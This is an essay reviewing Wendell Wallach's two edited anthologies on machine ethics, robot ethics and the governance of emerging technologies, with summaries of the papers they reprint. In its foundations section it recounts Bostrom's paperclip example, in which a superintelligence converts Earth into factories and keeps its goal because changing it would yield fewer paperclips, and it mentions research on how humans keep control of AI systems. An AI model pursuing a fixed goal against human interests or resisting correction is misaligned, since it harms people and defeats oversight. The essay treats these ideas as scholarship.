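# Wendell Wallach's edited volumes on machine ethics and on the governance of emerging technologies

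## What are these books, and how did Wallach come to edit them?

*Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* and *Emerging Technologies: Ethics, Law and Governance* are two large collections of scholarly papers that Routledge published in late 2016. Wendell Wallach, a lecturer and consultant at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, edited the first with Peter Asaro, a philosopher who works on robots, and the second with Gary Marchant, a law professor. *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (Wallach and Asaro, 2017) collects 35 pieces on how people should design and treat robots, and on whether engineers can build machines that make explicit moral decisions. *Emerging Technologies* (Marchant and Wallach, 2017) covers the governance of technologies whose uses and effects are still uncertain, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Governance includes all the ways a society steers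 a technology, from statutes to professional codes and public pressure. Both books belong to The Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies, an eight-volume set with Wallach as general editor.

### What the editors of a reprint anthology decide

Both books are reprint anthologies, and nearly everything in them had already appeared elsewhere. The editors of such a book choose the papers, put them in order and write a new introduction, so a student who first learns about a subject from an anthology learns it in the editors' arrangement. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Keith Miller, who edited another volume in the same library, titled their introduction *Ethics and Information Technologies: History and Themes of a Research Field*, and the subtitle is a fair description of what these introductions are meant to cover.

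Most of the 35 pieces in *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* come from journals of philosophy, computing and law, but Wallach and Asaro also included an excerpt from a handbook chapter by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and a 2014 *Wired* article by the philosopher Patrick Lin about self-driving cars. Six of the pieces come from two journal issues published in 2006, three from the *International Review of Information Ethics* and three from *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The book is arranged by theme, so its oldest piece, Lawrence Solum's 1992 article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences, is thirty-first, under law and policy. Roger Clarke's articles of 1993 and 1994 on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics come first.

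The editors also included their own papers, one by Asaro and two with Wallach as first author. A reader might reasonably trust the selection less for that. But Wallach remembers the early researchers as a small group, and a history of their field without his own papers would have been incomplete.

### From a Yale working group to Baden-Baden

Wallach came to the subject from business. He ran two computer consulting companies in the 1980s and 1990s and sold his interest in both in 2001, according to Wikipedia's article *Wendell Wallach*. He described what followed in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). He wanted to write some books, found that he was behind on cognitive science, and was eventually invited to the first meeting of a working group on technology and ethics at Yale. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher later known for his work on superintelligence,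 had started the group with Bonnie Kaplan. Bostrom left after about a year. A year after that, Kaplan had an accident and Wallach took over as chair, in 2005 according to Wikipedia.

In 2004 and 2005 he also taught undergraduate seminars at Yale on robot ethics. According to a biography published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological risk, he taught the first course anywhere on machine ethics. Biographies often include claims like this, but there were few other courses on the subject at the time.

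The meetings that mattered most for the later anthology took place in Baden-Baden, Germany, where George Lasker organised a conference on systems research and cybernetics. In 2002 he asked Iva Smit, a consultant, to chair a workshop there on decision making in humans and in artificial intelligence. Wallach joined her as co-chair in later years. Participants in these workshops included Bostrom, the philosopher Colin Allen, and the computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Anderson, who were working on ethical programs.

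Wallach recalls that he met Allen at Baden-Baden, and that the two of them and Smit ("Eva Schmidt" in the podcast's transcript) began to think about what they called machine morality, meaning ways to implement moral decision-making faculties in computers and robots. The Andersons called much the same project "machine ethics", and theirs became the usual name. Eliezer Yudkowsky was meanwhile writing about "friendly AI". As Wallach tells it, Yudkowsky's circle started from the problem of taming a superintelligence, whereas the machine ethicists wanted to take the first steps by giving machines that might soon exist some sensitivity to moral considerations.

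Wallach's first editing job came out of these workshops. With Smit and Lasker he edited the proceedings of the 2003 symposium, *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Windsor, Ontario, the same year. The volume included a short paper by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI, which Wallach and Asaro reprinted thirteen years later as the fifth piece in their anthology. References to the original are unreliable. One bibliographic record lists "George Baker" as the third editor, and the anthology's own contents list places Bostrom's paper in volume 11, presumably because someone misread the Roman numeral II.

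The Baden-Baden trio kept writing together. Allen, Wallach and Smit opened *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it toward one, and asked what a computer would do in the driver's place. They published a longer paper in 2008, which Wallach and Asaro reprinted. The three had also planned a book to map the new field, but Smit dropped out, and Wallach and Allen published *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* with Oxford University Press in 2009.

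### Two books of his own

*Moral Machines* is the best guide to how Wallach saw the field before he anthologised it. He and Allen placed machines on a chart with axes for autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a very small amount of each, since it responds to temperature and acts without anyone's help. "Operational morality" is further out, where designers can foresee nearly every situation the machine will meet and program its responses in advance. When they cannot foresee them all, the machine needs some ethical routines of its own, which Wallach and Allen called "functional morality". Full moral agency is at the high end of both axes.

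In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), Wallach went over the book's answer to how the middle kind might be built. A top-down approach starts from a stated principle or set of rules, which might be utilitarianism, the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws. But people disagree about the principles, and applying them takes more understanding than machines had. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, but a robot on a battlefield may be unable to tell whether a surgeon with a knife is treating a soldier or killing him. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns right from wrong somewhat as a child does. Wallach and Allen found weaknesses in both approaches and concluded that any way forward would have to combine them. They also asked whether reasoning would be enough, or whether a moral machine would need emotions,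 a body, consciousness and an understanding of other minds.

A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought Wallach and Allen were too pessimistic about top-down design. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already encoded an empirically based moral principle in a logic program that could produce understandable reasons for its choices. The reviewer also argued that Wallach and Allen's catch-all category of "(ro)bots" distorted the field and obscured the urgency of robot ethics. The later anthology has separate parts for robot ethics and machine ethics.

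Wallach's second book, *A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control*, came out in 2015 and covered far more than robots. In the talk that became Carnegie Council's *A Dangerous Master* (2015), he listed disasters in which technology had played a part, including thalidomide, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the financial crisis over derivatives. He predicted more of them, arguing that societies increasingly rely on complex systems that they barely understand and that sometimes behave unpredictably. He added that innovation is speeding up without effective ethical and legal oversight, and that particular technologies bring many different harms of their own. He had meant the book as a primer that would give ordinary readers the confidence to join the discussion, but he admitted in 2021 that many gave up after a few chapters because he had "scared the bejesus out of them".

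The two books correspond closely to the two anthologies, one on moral machines and one on the oversight of technology in general. The Future of Life Institute's first conference, held in Puerto Rico in 2015, also bears on the first anthology. Wallach heard AI researchers there talk about "value alignment", the problem of getting an AI system's values to match people's. He and the philosopher James Moor were the only attendees who had been active in machine ethics, and he realised that most people using the new term had little or no idea that the older field existed. He then used a grant from the institute to run three annual workshops to bring the groups together, with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman as co-chairs.

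*Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* includes the institute's open letter on AI research and the accompanying list of research priorities as appendices to the introduction, before the first reprinted paper. Wallach does not connect the anthology with what he learned in Puerto Rico, but he had just met a roomful of newcomers who did not know this literature existed, which was a good reason to collect it in a book.

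### The co-editors

Asaro was teaching media studies at the New School in New York when the anthology appeared. His "What should we want from a robot ethic?" (2006), written while he was at Umeå University in Sweden, treated responsibility as a matter for whole "socio-technical systems", meaning the robot and the people and institutions around it. He had also written on military robots and just war theory, in a collection that Canning and Dabringer introduced in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*. He brought the social and political side of the subject to his partnership with Wallach, who had worked mostly on the machine's own decisions.

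Marchant came from the law school of Arizona State University, where Wallach held a fellowship at the Center for Law, Science and Innovation. He had already edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, a book on the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than the law. Wallach says that he and Marchant spent years lamenting this problem to each other until, over coffee, they asked what they would do about it if they had the influence. Their answer was a new kind of coordinating body, which became the idea most closely tied to their joint work.

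### The library

The publisher's description of *The Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2017) gives the set's length as 4,220 pages and its purpose as showing how broad the challenges are, and how hard the adjustments, when a society tries to gain the benefits of new technology while keeping the harms small. It adds that the path of any technology is uncertain, because discoveries and the merging of research areas open up possibilities that no one expected. The intended readers are lecturers, scholars, students and, at this size, libraries. Each subject went to specialists:

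- Murray and Voo (2016), in *The Ethics of Sports Technologies and Human Enhancement*, dealt with doping, devices such as hypoxic chambers, and the prospect of genetically engineered athletes. Some of their material is much older than the word "emerging" suggests: the first two papers date from 1986 and 1983.
- Caplan and Parent (2016), in *The Ethical Challenges of Emerging Medical Technologies*, covered medicine.
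- Miller and Taddeo (2017), in *The Ethics of Information Technologies*, collected three decades of debate on privacy, online trust, the responsibilities of software developers and other questions. Machine ethics is among their topics too, so the library visits it twice.
- Gaymon Bennett edited the volume on biotechnology.
- Maynard and Stilgoe (2017), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology, Geoengineering, and Clean Energy*, put the very small and the planetary into one book of 554 pages.
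- Braden Allenby, Marchant's earlier co-editor, took military and security technologies. His volume came first, in May 2015, by the date on the series page of Routledge's *The Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies*.

The two volumes that Wallach co-edited complete the set of eight. The publisher's description mentions eight volumes but lists only seven subjects, omitting machine ethics and robot ethics. Perhaps whoever wrote it counted robots under information technology.

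Every volume begins with a preface to the whole series, followed by the editors' own introduction. In the 2021 interview, Wallach called for "trans maps", which are primers on large areas of knowledge that enable an outsider to ask an expert the right questions and notice the expert's hidden assumptions. He was talking about education in general and did not mention the library, but his description closely fits what eight large volumes of other people's papers might do.

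### Why the dates differ

Citations date the first editions of these books to 2016, 2017 or 2020. A German bookseller lists the hardback of *Emerging Technologies* (2016) as published on 1 November 2016, with 540 pages. The hardback of *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics*, with 566 pages, followed on 29 November. Both have a 2017 copyright date, as books printed late in the year often do. The e-book of *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* came out only in September 2020, so the British Library dates that version to 2020. The sports volume also has a 2020 e-book, so Routledge seems to have converted at least part of the series together.

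The dates given for the boxed set range from 21 December 2016, on Routledge's series page, to 16 January 2017, in the bookseller's listing. Wallach's biographies also differ, with the World Economic Forum's *Wendell Wallach* giving 2016 and the Machine Ethics Podcast's *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* giving "Winter 2017".

A February 2016 announcement of *The Ethics of Nanotechnology, Geoengineering, and Clean Energy* (2016) lists Ashgate as the publisher and Stilgoe, Maynard and Wallach as the editors. Routledge's parent company had bought Ashgate the year before, and the finished book came out under the Routledge name with only Maynard and Stilgoe as editors.

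## How does "Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics" define and divide its field?

Wallach and Asaro divide the field in two in their introduction. Robot ethics, or roboethics, deals with how people should design, deploy and treat robots, and with how robots will change the ways people behave toward each other. Machine ethics, or machine morality, deals with the prospects for computers and robots that make explicit moral decisions. To make such decisions, an increasingly autonomous robot would have to recognise when it is in an ethically significant situation and factor human ethical concerns into its choice of what to do. Most of the machine ethics papers in the book are about making the choice, though recognising the situation may well be the harder problem.

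The editors concede that there is no firm line between the fields. Some scholars treat machine ethics as a part of robot ethics, and many contributors think their work belongs to both. For example, the last paper in the robot ethics part, by Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, is about the moral competence a social robot would need, which sounds like machine ethics.

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) found that people use the phrase "ethics in robotics" for three things: the moral rules that designers give a robot, the conduct of designers and users, and the way people treat robots. The anthology puts the first under machine ethics and the other two under robot ethics. But Asaro wanted a single framework for all three, because he thought each was an aspect of one question, how to distribute moral responsibility among the people and machines in a system.

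Asaro also doubted that every agent is either moral or amoral. Children are somewhere in between, since they cannot sign contracts and the law does not hold them fully responsible. He placed robots on a similar continuum. A robot at the low end makes choices that matter morally but does no moral reasoning. Another version of the paper gives the example of choosing which of several dying patients gets the last dose of a medicine, a choice that has moral weight even if someone makes it by rolling dice. Robots with some ethical reasoning come next, followed by robots that can learn new ethical lessons. Full moral agency might also require consciousness or the ability to feel pain. Asaro's main worry was that people would credit robots with agency too early and so avoid responsibility for what they use robots to do.

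### Foundations, and a paper about superintelligence

The five papers in the first part introduce problems that later authors take for granted. Roger Clarke's two articles treat Asimov's robot stories as a long test of the three laws. The laws do badly because their terms are ambiguous, they conflict, and a robot needs a great deal of judgement to apply them. Clarke concluded that a set of rules cannot reliably constrain a robot's behaviour. Helen Nissenbaum's short paper is about the values that designers put into computer systems, often without noticing.

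Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked how anyone would know that a machine was moral. They considered a moral version of the Turing test, in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator can pick it out more often than chance. Allen and colleagues later acknowledged that behaving like a human may be too low a standard. A machine could also fail because the interrogator recognised it by its better behaviour. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the interrogator says which of the two acted less morally.

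In the fifth paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would be the most important invention ever made, because it would do the research in every other field. If ethics is partly a matter of thinking well, such a machine could also surpass humans at ethics. But skill at moral reasoning would not give it good goals. Its designers would choose its original goals, and they could choose badly. In Bostrom's now-famous example, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would have no reason to change that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

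Bostrom's remedy was to give the machine philanthropy as its "supergoal", the goal that all its other goals serve. He writes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the builders might fail to do this by mistake, or might deliberately build a machine that serves only a select group of people.

The two Future of Life Institute texts in the appendices, both from 2015, turn a similar concern into a research agenda. The short open letter calls for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. The longer list of priorities divides robustness into four problems. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system correctly, and validity concerns whether a correctly built system might still behave in ways nobody wants. Security covers deliberate manipulation, and control covers how people can keep or regain command of a running system.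 The list also names machine ethics, giving the example of a self-driving car that must weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property. Computer scientists could start on the list's problems with existing systems, whereas Bostrom had discussed what goals a superintelligence should have.

### Living with robots

The robot ethics part is the longest, with eleven papers, and is mostly about what happens to people. In Robert Sparrow's "Turing triage test", a hospital loses power and an administrator has to choose between a patient's life support and an intelligent computer. Sparrow proposes that machines will have the moral standing of persons only when this is a real dilemma, comparable to choosing between two patients. He doubts that a machine could meet the test, because it is hard to see how people could feel the right kind of remorse or grief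 over a machine.

Noel and Amanda Sharkey write about robots that look after children, which are much closer to the market. They worry about parents who leave children with a robot for most of the day, though an hour with one that keeps the child safe and amused may do no harm. They also worry about how a carer that only appears to care will affect a child's emotional attachments. Sherry Turkle, who studied children and old people with robotic toys and companions, was similarly interested in how readily people respond to a machine that seems to need them. Nearly all these questions would remain even if the robot could reason about ethics and followed excellent principles.

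### Can anyone build a moral machine?

James Moor's paper opens the machine ethics part and supplies much of its vocabulary. He sorts machines into four kinds of ethical agent:

- An *ethical-impact agent* has good or bad effects, whatever its design. One of Moor's examples is the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has safe or decent behaviour built in, like an aircraft's autopilot. Vice can be built in too, and a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam is an implicit unethical agent.
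- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information, work out what to do with it, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* is like an adult human, with consciousness, intentions and free will.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents and leaving open whether a machine could ever be a full one. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a later article for general readers, he again defends machine ethics as a legitimate and important field. But he expects the work to be difficult, since philosophers do not agree on ethics and computers lack common sense.

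Wallach, Allen and Smit's 2008 paper is about method and compares the same top-down and bottom-up approaches as *Moral Machines*. Wallach (2007) had explained in a lecture why he found the main top-down theories "quite problematic" for a computer. In systems of duties, the duties conflict. Applying any of the theories also requires knowledge of human psychology and of an action's effects, and a machine needs some way to stop calculating. Stopping is especially difficult for a utilitarian machine because it has to choose the action with the best consequences, and the consequences never end.

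Bottom-up design, which can use simulated evolution or childlike learning, avoids writing down an ethical theory, but someone still has to define success. Wallach asked how a programmer running simulated evolution would specify the survival of the "most moral". Childlike learning is no safer, because it is unreliable even in children. Aristotle's virtues are a possible model for a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design. A designer can name a virtue such as honesty in advance, and the machine can acquire it through practice.

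Wallach and Allen took the idea further with the computer scientist Stan Franklin in *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011), the paper that closes the machine ethics part. They use Franklin's LIDA, a model of human cognition in which many small processes search the current situation for particular features and compete for the system's attention. The winner's information goes out to the whole system, which then selects an action. Franklin estimates that this cycle repeats five to ten times a second. Thousands of these processes could be looking for morally relevant features. This is one of the few proposals in the book for the capability that the editors list first, noticing that a situation is ethically significant. But it was a design sketch, and Wallach and colleagues say only that the model could "in principle" accommodate the other faculties a moral machine might need, such as empathy.

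Thomas Powers closely examined one top-down theory, Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which people should act only on maxims, or personal rules of action, that they could will everyone to follow. A computer might apply this test by turning a maxim into a universal rule, looking for contradictions, and classifying the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. But few immoral maxims contradict themselves by logic alone. If everyone made false promises, for example, nobody would go on believing promises, and a machine would need that fact about people to find the contradiction. Powers therefore adds common-sense assumptions that hold unless there is an exception. The machine must also test each new maxim against those it has already accepted, so the order in which it considers them can affect what it forbids. Powers sees that it needs rules of priority, but it is unclear what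 would justify them.

Drew McDermott thought that even solving all this would leave something out. He agreed that ethical reasoning is hard because it involves analogies, vague precepts and conflicts between them. But he distinguished reasoning about ethics from making ethical decisions, which he tied to a conflict between what an agent wants and what it ought to do. He imagined a program that plans a voyage carrying slave workers to Dubai. It has explicit principles about the welfare of the people running the operation and reasons carefully from them, but its reasoning never takes into account that the slavery is wrong. It might even count as an explicit ethical agent on a loose reading of Moor's definition. To make an ethical decision in McDermott's sense, a program would have to be capable of temptation, and he did not think anyone knew how to build such a program or had much reason to.

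Whether this matters depends on what the machine is for. A hospital wants safe recommendations and doesn't need a computer that struggles with its conscience. But the hospital should still worry about McDermott's slave ship example, because it shows that explicit principles don't protect the people they leave out. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) later made the broader objection that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is.

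### A machine that deals with a patient's refusal

Michael and Susan Anderson's 2007 article is useful for testing these arguments because it describes a working program. In the article's dilemma, a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

The Andersons started from "prima facie" duties, which a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides them. They used three from medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). Each possible action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and applies a rule to the differences.

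To see the arithmetic, imagine a patient who refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicine and is likely to die without it. These scores are invented for illustration, on the Andersons' scale:

| Duty | Try again | Accept refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program learned its rule from examples. The Andersons counted only 18 possible cases with the duties and scores they had chosen. They gave the program four of these with the correct answer, plus the same four reversed as examples of the wrong answer. The program started with a rule that treated every action as better than every other, then added conditions until the rule accepted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The final rule was that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if the decision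 is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

So the worker should try again with the frightened patient. If another patient refuses the same antibiotic freely and with full understanding, the rule requires the worker to accept, even though that patient may die. The rule also requires the worker to accept a frightened patient's refusal when the treatment would bring only a modest benefit and going without it would do no harm.

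The rule gave the right answer in the 14 remaining cases, and the Andersons believed that nobody had stated it explicitly before. This is a nice but small result. They took the right answers from a book on medical decisions and assumed that bioethicists agreed with those answers. A person also has to do much of the moral reasoning before the program starts, by judging whether fear has made a refusal less than autonomous. The program has the second of the editors' two capabilities, but only for one type of dilemma, and it does not need the first because its designers have already specified the dilemma.

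The Andersons built two prototypes on the rule. MedEthEx asks a health-care worker about the case, gives advice and explains it. EthEl acts on its own, reminding a patient to take medicine and deciding when to report a refusal to an overseer, probably a doctor. The doctor enters the time for the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause and the greatest benefit expected from taking it. The doctor also enters how many hours it would take for the harm to occur and for the benefit to be lost. As the hours pass, the scores for harm and lost benefit change until the rule favours a reminder. If the patient ignores the reminders, the scores may eventually favour calling the doctor. EthEl would soon call about a missed heart drug but might never call about a missed dose of a mild painkiller. The Andersons conclude that EthEl minimally meets Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent. In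 *Robot Be Good*, they later told general readers that robots assisting the elderly may face ethical dilemmas even in seemingly everyday situations.

Two papers in the robot ethics part raise questions about EthEl that cannot be answered from its scores. Aimee van Wynsberghe proposes that designers begin with the practice of care that a robot will enter. She uses four elements from care ethics: attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence, and the response of the person cared for. A nurse who brings a pill may notice that the patient has not eaten, or learn that the last dose made her sick. The doctor's inputs to EthEl do not include why the patient refuses. Before anyone built the machine, van Wynsberghe would ask who currently notices these things.

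Shannon Vallor would ask about the caregiver as well. She argues that people develop empathy and learn to give and accept help partly by looking after others, so caregivers who hand over the work may lose some of that. She still does not oppose care robots, since an exhausted caregiver may need relief to keep caring well. A daughter who no longer has to remind her father about his pills might visit less, or she might have more energy for a proper visit. Vallor would ask which of these EthEl makes more likely.

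### Who is responsible for what a machine does?

The Andersons answered the objection that a machine without consciousness or free will could not be ethical by arguing that it can do the right thing and justify it without being morally responsible for it. The six papers on moral agency begin from roughly this point, and the dispute between the first two is the clearest in the book.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders separate moral agency from having a mind. They define an agent as something interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without outside prompting) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it does so). It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. For example, someone watching a machine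 learn noughts and crosses over a tournament sees a player that adapts, while someone who can see its workings finds only a fixed procedure for updating its moves. Floridi and Sanders call a program that causes harm accountable, as the source of that harm, without saying that it deserves blame, and the remedy may be to modify or delete it. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, also held that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent, but he set further conditions, including behaviour that makes sense only if one ascribes to the robot an "intention" to do good or harm.

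Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller reply that a level of abstraction cannot settle the matter, because people choose it and some choices hide the humans who make and run the system. They think the argument is less about what computers are than about how society should think of them. They want to keep computer systems "tethered" to the people who create and deploy them. If EthEl failed to call the doctor and a patient died, Floridi and Sanders could identify the program as the source of the harm and have it corrected. Johnson and Miller would also want to know who typed in the number of hours and who decided that 18 cases were enough.

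Those questions can still be asked under Floridi and Sanders's definition. Johnson and Miller's objection is stronger as a prediction about institutions, which often have good reasons to prefer that a mistake be attributed to a machine. Asaro had given the same warning. Later in this part, Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrite Asimov's laws to the same effect. Their first law forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

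### From moral agents to legal ones

The last five papers move from morality to law, where courts must decide cases even when the philosophical questions are unsettled. Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else, and whether one could claim constitutional rights. The law already treats corporations as persons for some purposes, so a legal person need not be human. Asaro also looked to corporate liability, but as a way to hold someone legally responsible for harm a robot causes. In the final paper, David Gunkel considers what people might owe machines and questions the usual practice of first deciding which properties qualify a being for rights.

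Patrick Lin's *Wired* article concerns a more immediate case, the self-driving car. Eight years earlier, Asaro had called such a car technologically sophisticated but "morally simplistic", because a well-designed one that obeys the traffic laws should not hurt anyone. Lin disagrees, and considers a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A program that minimises injury would steer toward the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so would penalise people for being careful. The programmer would have made that choice long before the crash, with time to think, which makes it harder to excuse than a driver's split-second reaction.

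## What does "Emerging Technologies: Ethics, Law and Governance" say about governing new technology?

According to the publisher's description, *Emerging Technologies* argues that societies need new models because existing frameworks are often inadequate for technologies such as synthetic biology and robotics. The editors criticize existing governance more strongly in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, where Wallach and Marchant (2018) cite their introduction to the anthology for a "total mismatch" between what governments do and what effective oversight would take. The publisher's weaker claim is much easier to defend and is enough to support the case for new models.

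The book reprints 28 papers in six parts, which run from whether technical objects can be political to who should coordinate all the people trying to govern them. Most of the papers reflect a concern about how fast technology develops.

### The pacing problem

In *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant told ASU News that regulators traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, but new technologies also raise questions about privacy, autonomy and enhancement. The law therefore has to cover new subjects while keeping up with faster change. His fullest account of this pacing problem is an earlier chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), which identifies two sides to it.

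One problem is that legislators write laws as if the facts will not change. In 1990 the US Congress tried to force states to meet the air quality standard for ozone by setting requirements that were harsher for states further from compliance. It tied these requirements to the existing standard, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. The agency changed the standard in 1997, the requirements stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed.

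Meanwhile, legal institutions are slowing down. Legislatures tend to act after a disaster and then leave the subject alone for years or decades. US agencies must do more and more analysis before a rule will survive in court. Administrative lawyers call this ossification, though they disagree about its extent. Courts follow precedent and can spend years on one case. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the appeals judges noted that they were ruling on conduct six years old, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

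Marchant illustrates the speed of technology with figures such as a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of DNA sequencing over a decade. These figures show that research is accelerating, but cheaper sequencing creates work for lawmakers only when people do something new with it. And in two of his best examples, the technology hardly changed, and the law fell behind what scientists knew about familiar hazards. One was ozone, an old pollutant. The other was the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. It became unworkable because scientists learned that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, and Congress didn't fix it until 1996.

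Marchant also concedes that delay can be useful. An early rule may lock in an inferior technology, and American juries had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before anyone had adequate data. But Askland, who introduced the book containing the chapter, warns that a technology is very hard to change once people have connected it to other systems. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, in which nobody knows enough to regulate a technology well early on, and it is too entrenched to control easily later.

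Marchant lists nine possible remedies, most of them ways to make law easier to revise. One is the sunset clause, under which a statute expires unless legislators renew it, and another is periodic review. California reviewed its 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars every two years, which let regulators adjust to what manufacturers could build but also led to repeated delays and strategic behaviour. Technology Liberation Front (2018) raised the possibility that the gap between technology and law is growing partly because the public wants it to, even if people express unease, in which case faster lawmaking would not always be popular.

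### Can anyone steer a technology?

*Emerging Technologies* opens with Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", from 1980. Winner accepted that social and economic forces shape technology, but he thought scholars who stopped there had ignored the objects themselves. In the reprinted text, he describes two ways an object can be political. One is to settle a dispute within a community. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his Chicago factory while he was fighting the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he stopped using them after three years, but by then he had destroyed the union.

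Winner's more famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He argued that their builder, Robert Moses, left as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb to block twelve-foot buses, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that traffic rules already barred buses from the parkways. The McCormick example supports Winner's point even if Joerges is right about the bridges.

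Other technologies may be inherently political, because they require or strongly favour certain arrangements of power. Winner quotes an environmentalist who thought that only a totalitarian society could rely safely on nuclear power. Winner found such claims much harder to assess. But the first kind of political technology is already a problem for regulators, because McCormick's machines had political effects without anyone misusing them.

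In a 2000 *Wired* article, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from those of nuclear weapons because small groups could use these technologies without rare materials, and because the products might copy themselves. He thought the only realistic response was what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

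John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had left society out of his forecast. Governments, courts, markets and social movements all push back on a technology as it develops. Genetically modified food, for instance, had looked unstoppable until the public objected. This is a good reply to Joy's sense of inevitability, but it is less reassuring, because people have to notice a problem before they can object to it, and Joy was worried about accidents that might spread too fast for that. Marchant sides with neither in his 2011 chapter. He thinks history makes relinquishment very unlikely for anything of great economic or military value, but he doesn't trust the existing checks to work in time.

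### Principles, and the people who live with the results

Amy Gutmann's paper presents five principles for developing new technologies well: public beneficence, responsible stewardship, intellectual freedom and responsibility, democratic deliberation, and justice and fairness. They come from the US presidential bioethics commission, which she chaired and which examined synthetic biology in 2010 after researchers made a bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome. The commission recommended "prudent vigilance", in which officials keep reassessing the risks as the field develops, rather than a moratorium or no restrictions on researchers. This is sensible advice, but it works only if a specific official is responsible for reassessing the risks.

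Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe go further in their paper on responsible research and innovation. They want the public to help decide what research is for, as well as which side effects are tolerable, and they want researchers to change course in response. In his paper, Alfred Nordmann questions whether responsible innovation needs even tentative knowledge of the future, though these aims seem to require some idea of where the research is heading.

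The third part is about the public. Paul Slovic describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The other two groups also considered whether a hazard was dreadful, unfamiliar or outside their control. Slovic took these concerns seriously, because an accident in a poorly understood system can be a sign of worse to come, even if it kills nobody.

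Sheila Jasanoff argued that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis are good at handling what experts can measure but tend to neglect the rest. She called for institutions to adopt "technologies of humility", methods that make officials ask how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how a society can learn from what goes wrong. Brian Wynne gave another reason for humility in his paper, where he argued that engineers often run complex systems by informal working rules that differ from the orderly picture they present in public.

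Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "Libertarian Paternalism" is an odd choice for this part. Thaler and Sunstein want officials to arrange options so that people tend to choose well but remain free to choose otherwise. Officials would be managing the public's choices, whereas Jasanoff wanted them to consult the public about official decisions.

### Precaution, applied to a carbon nanotube

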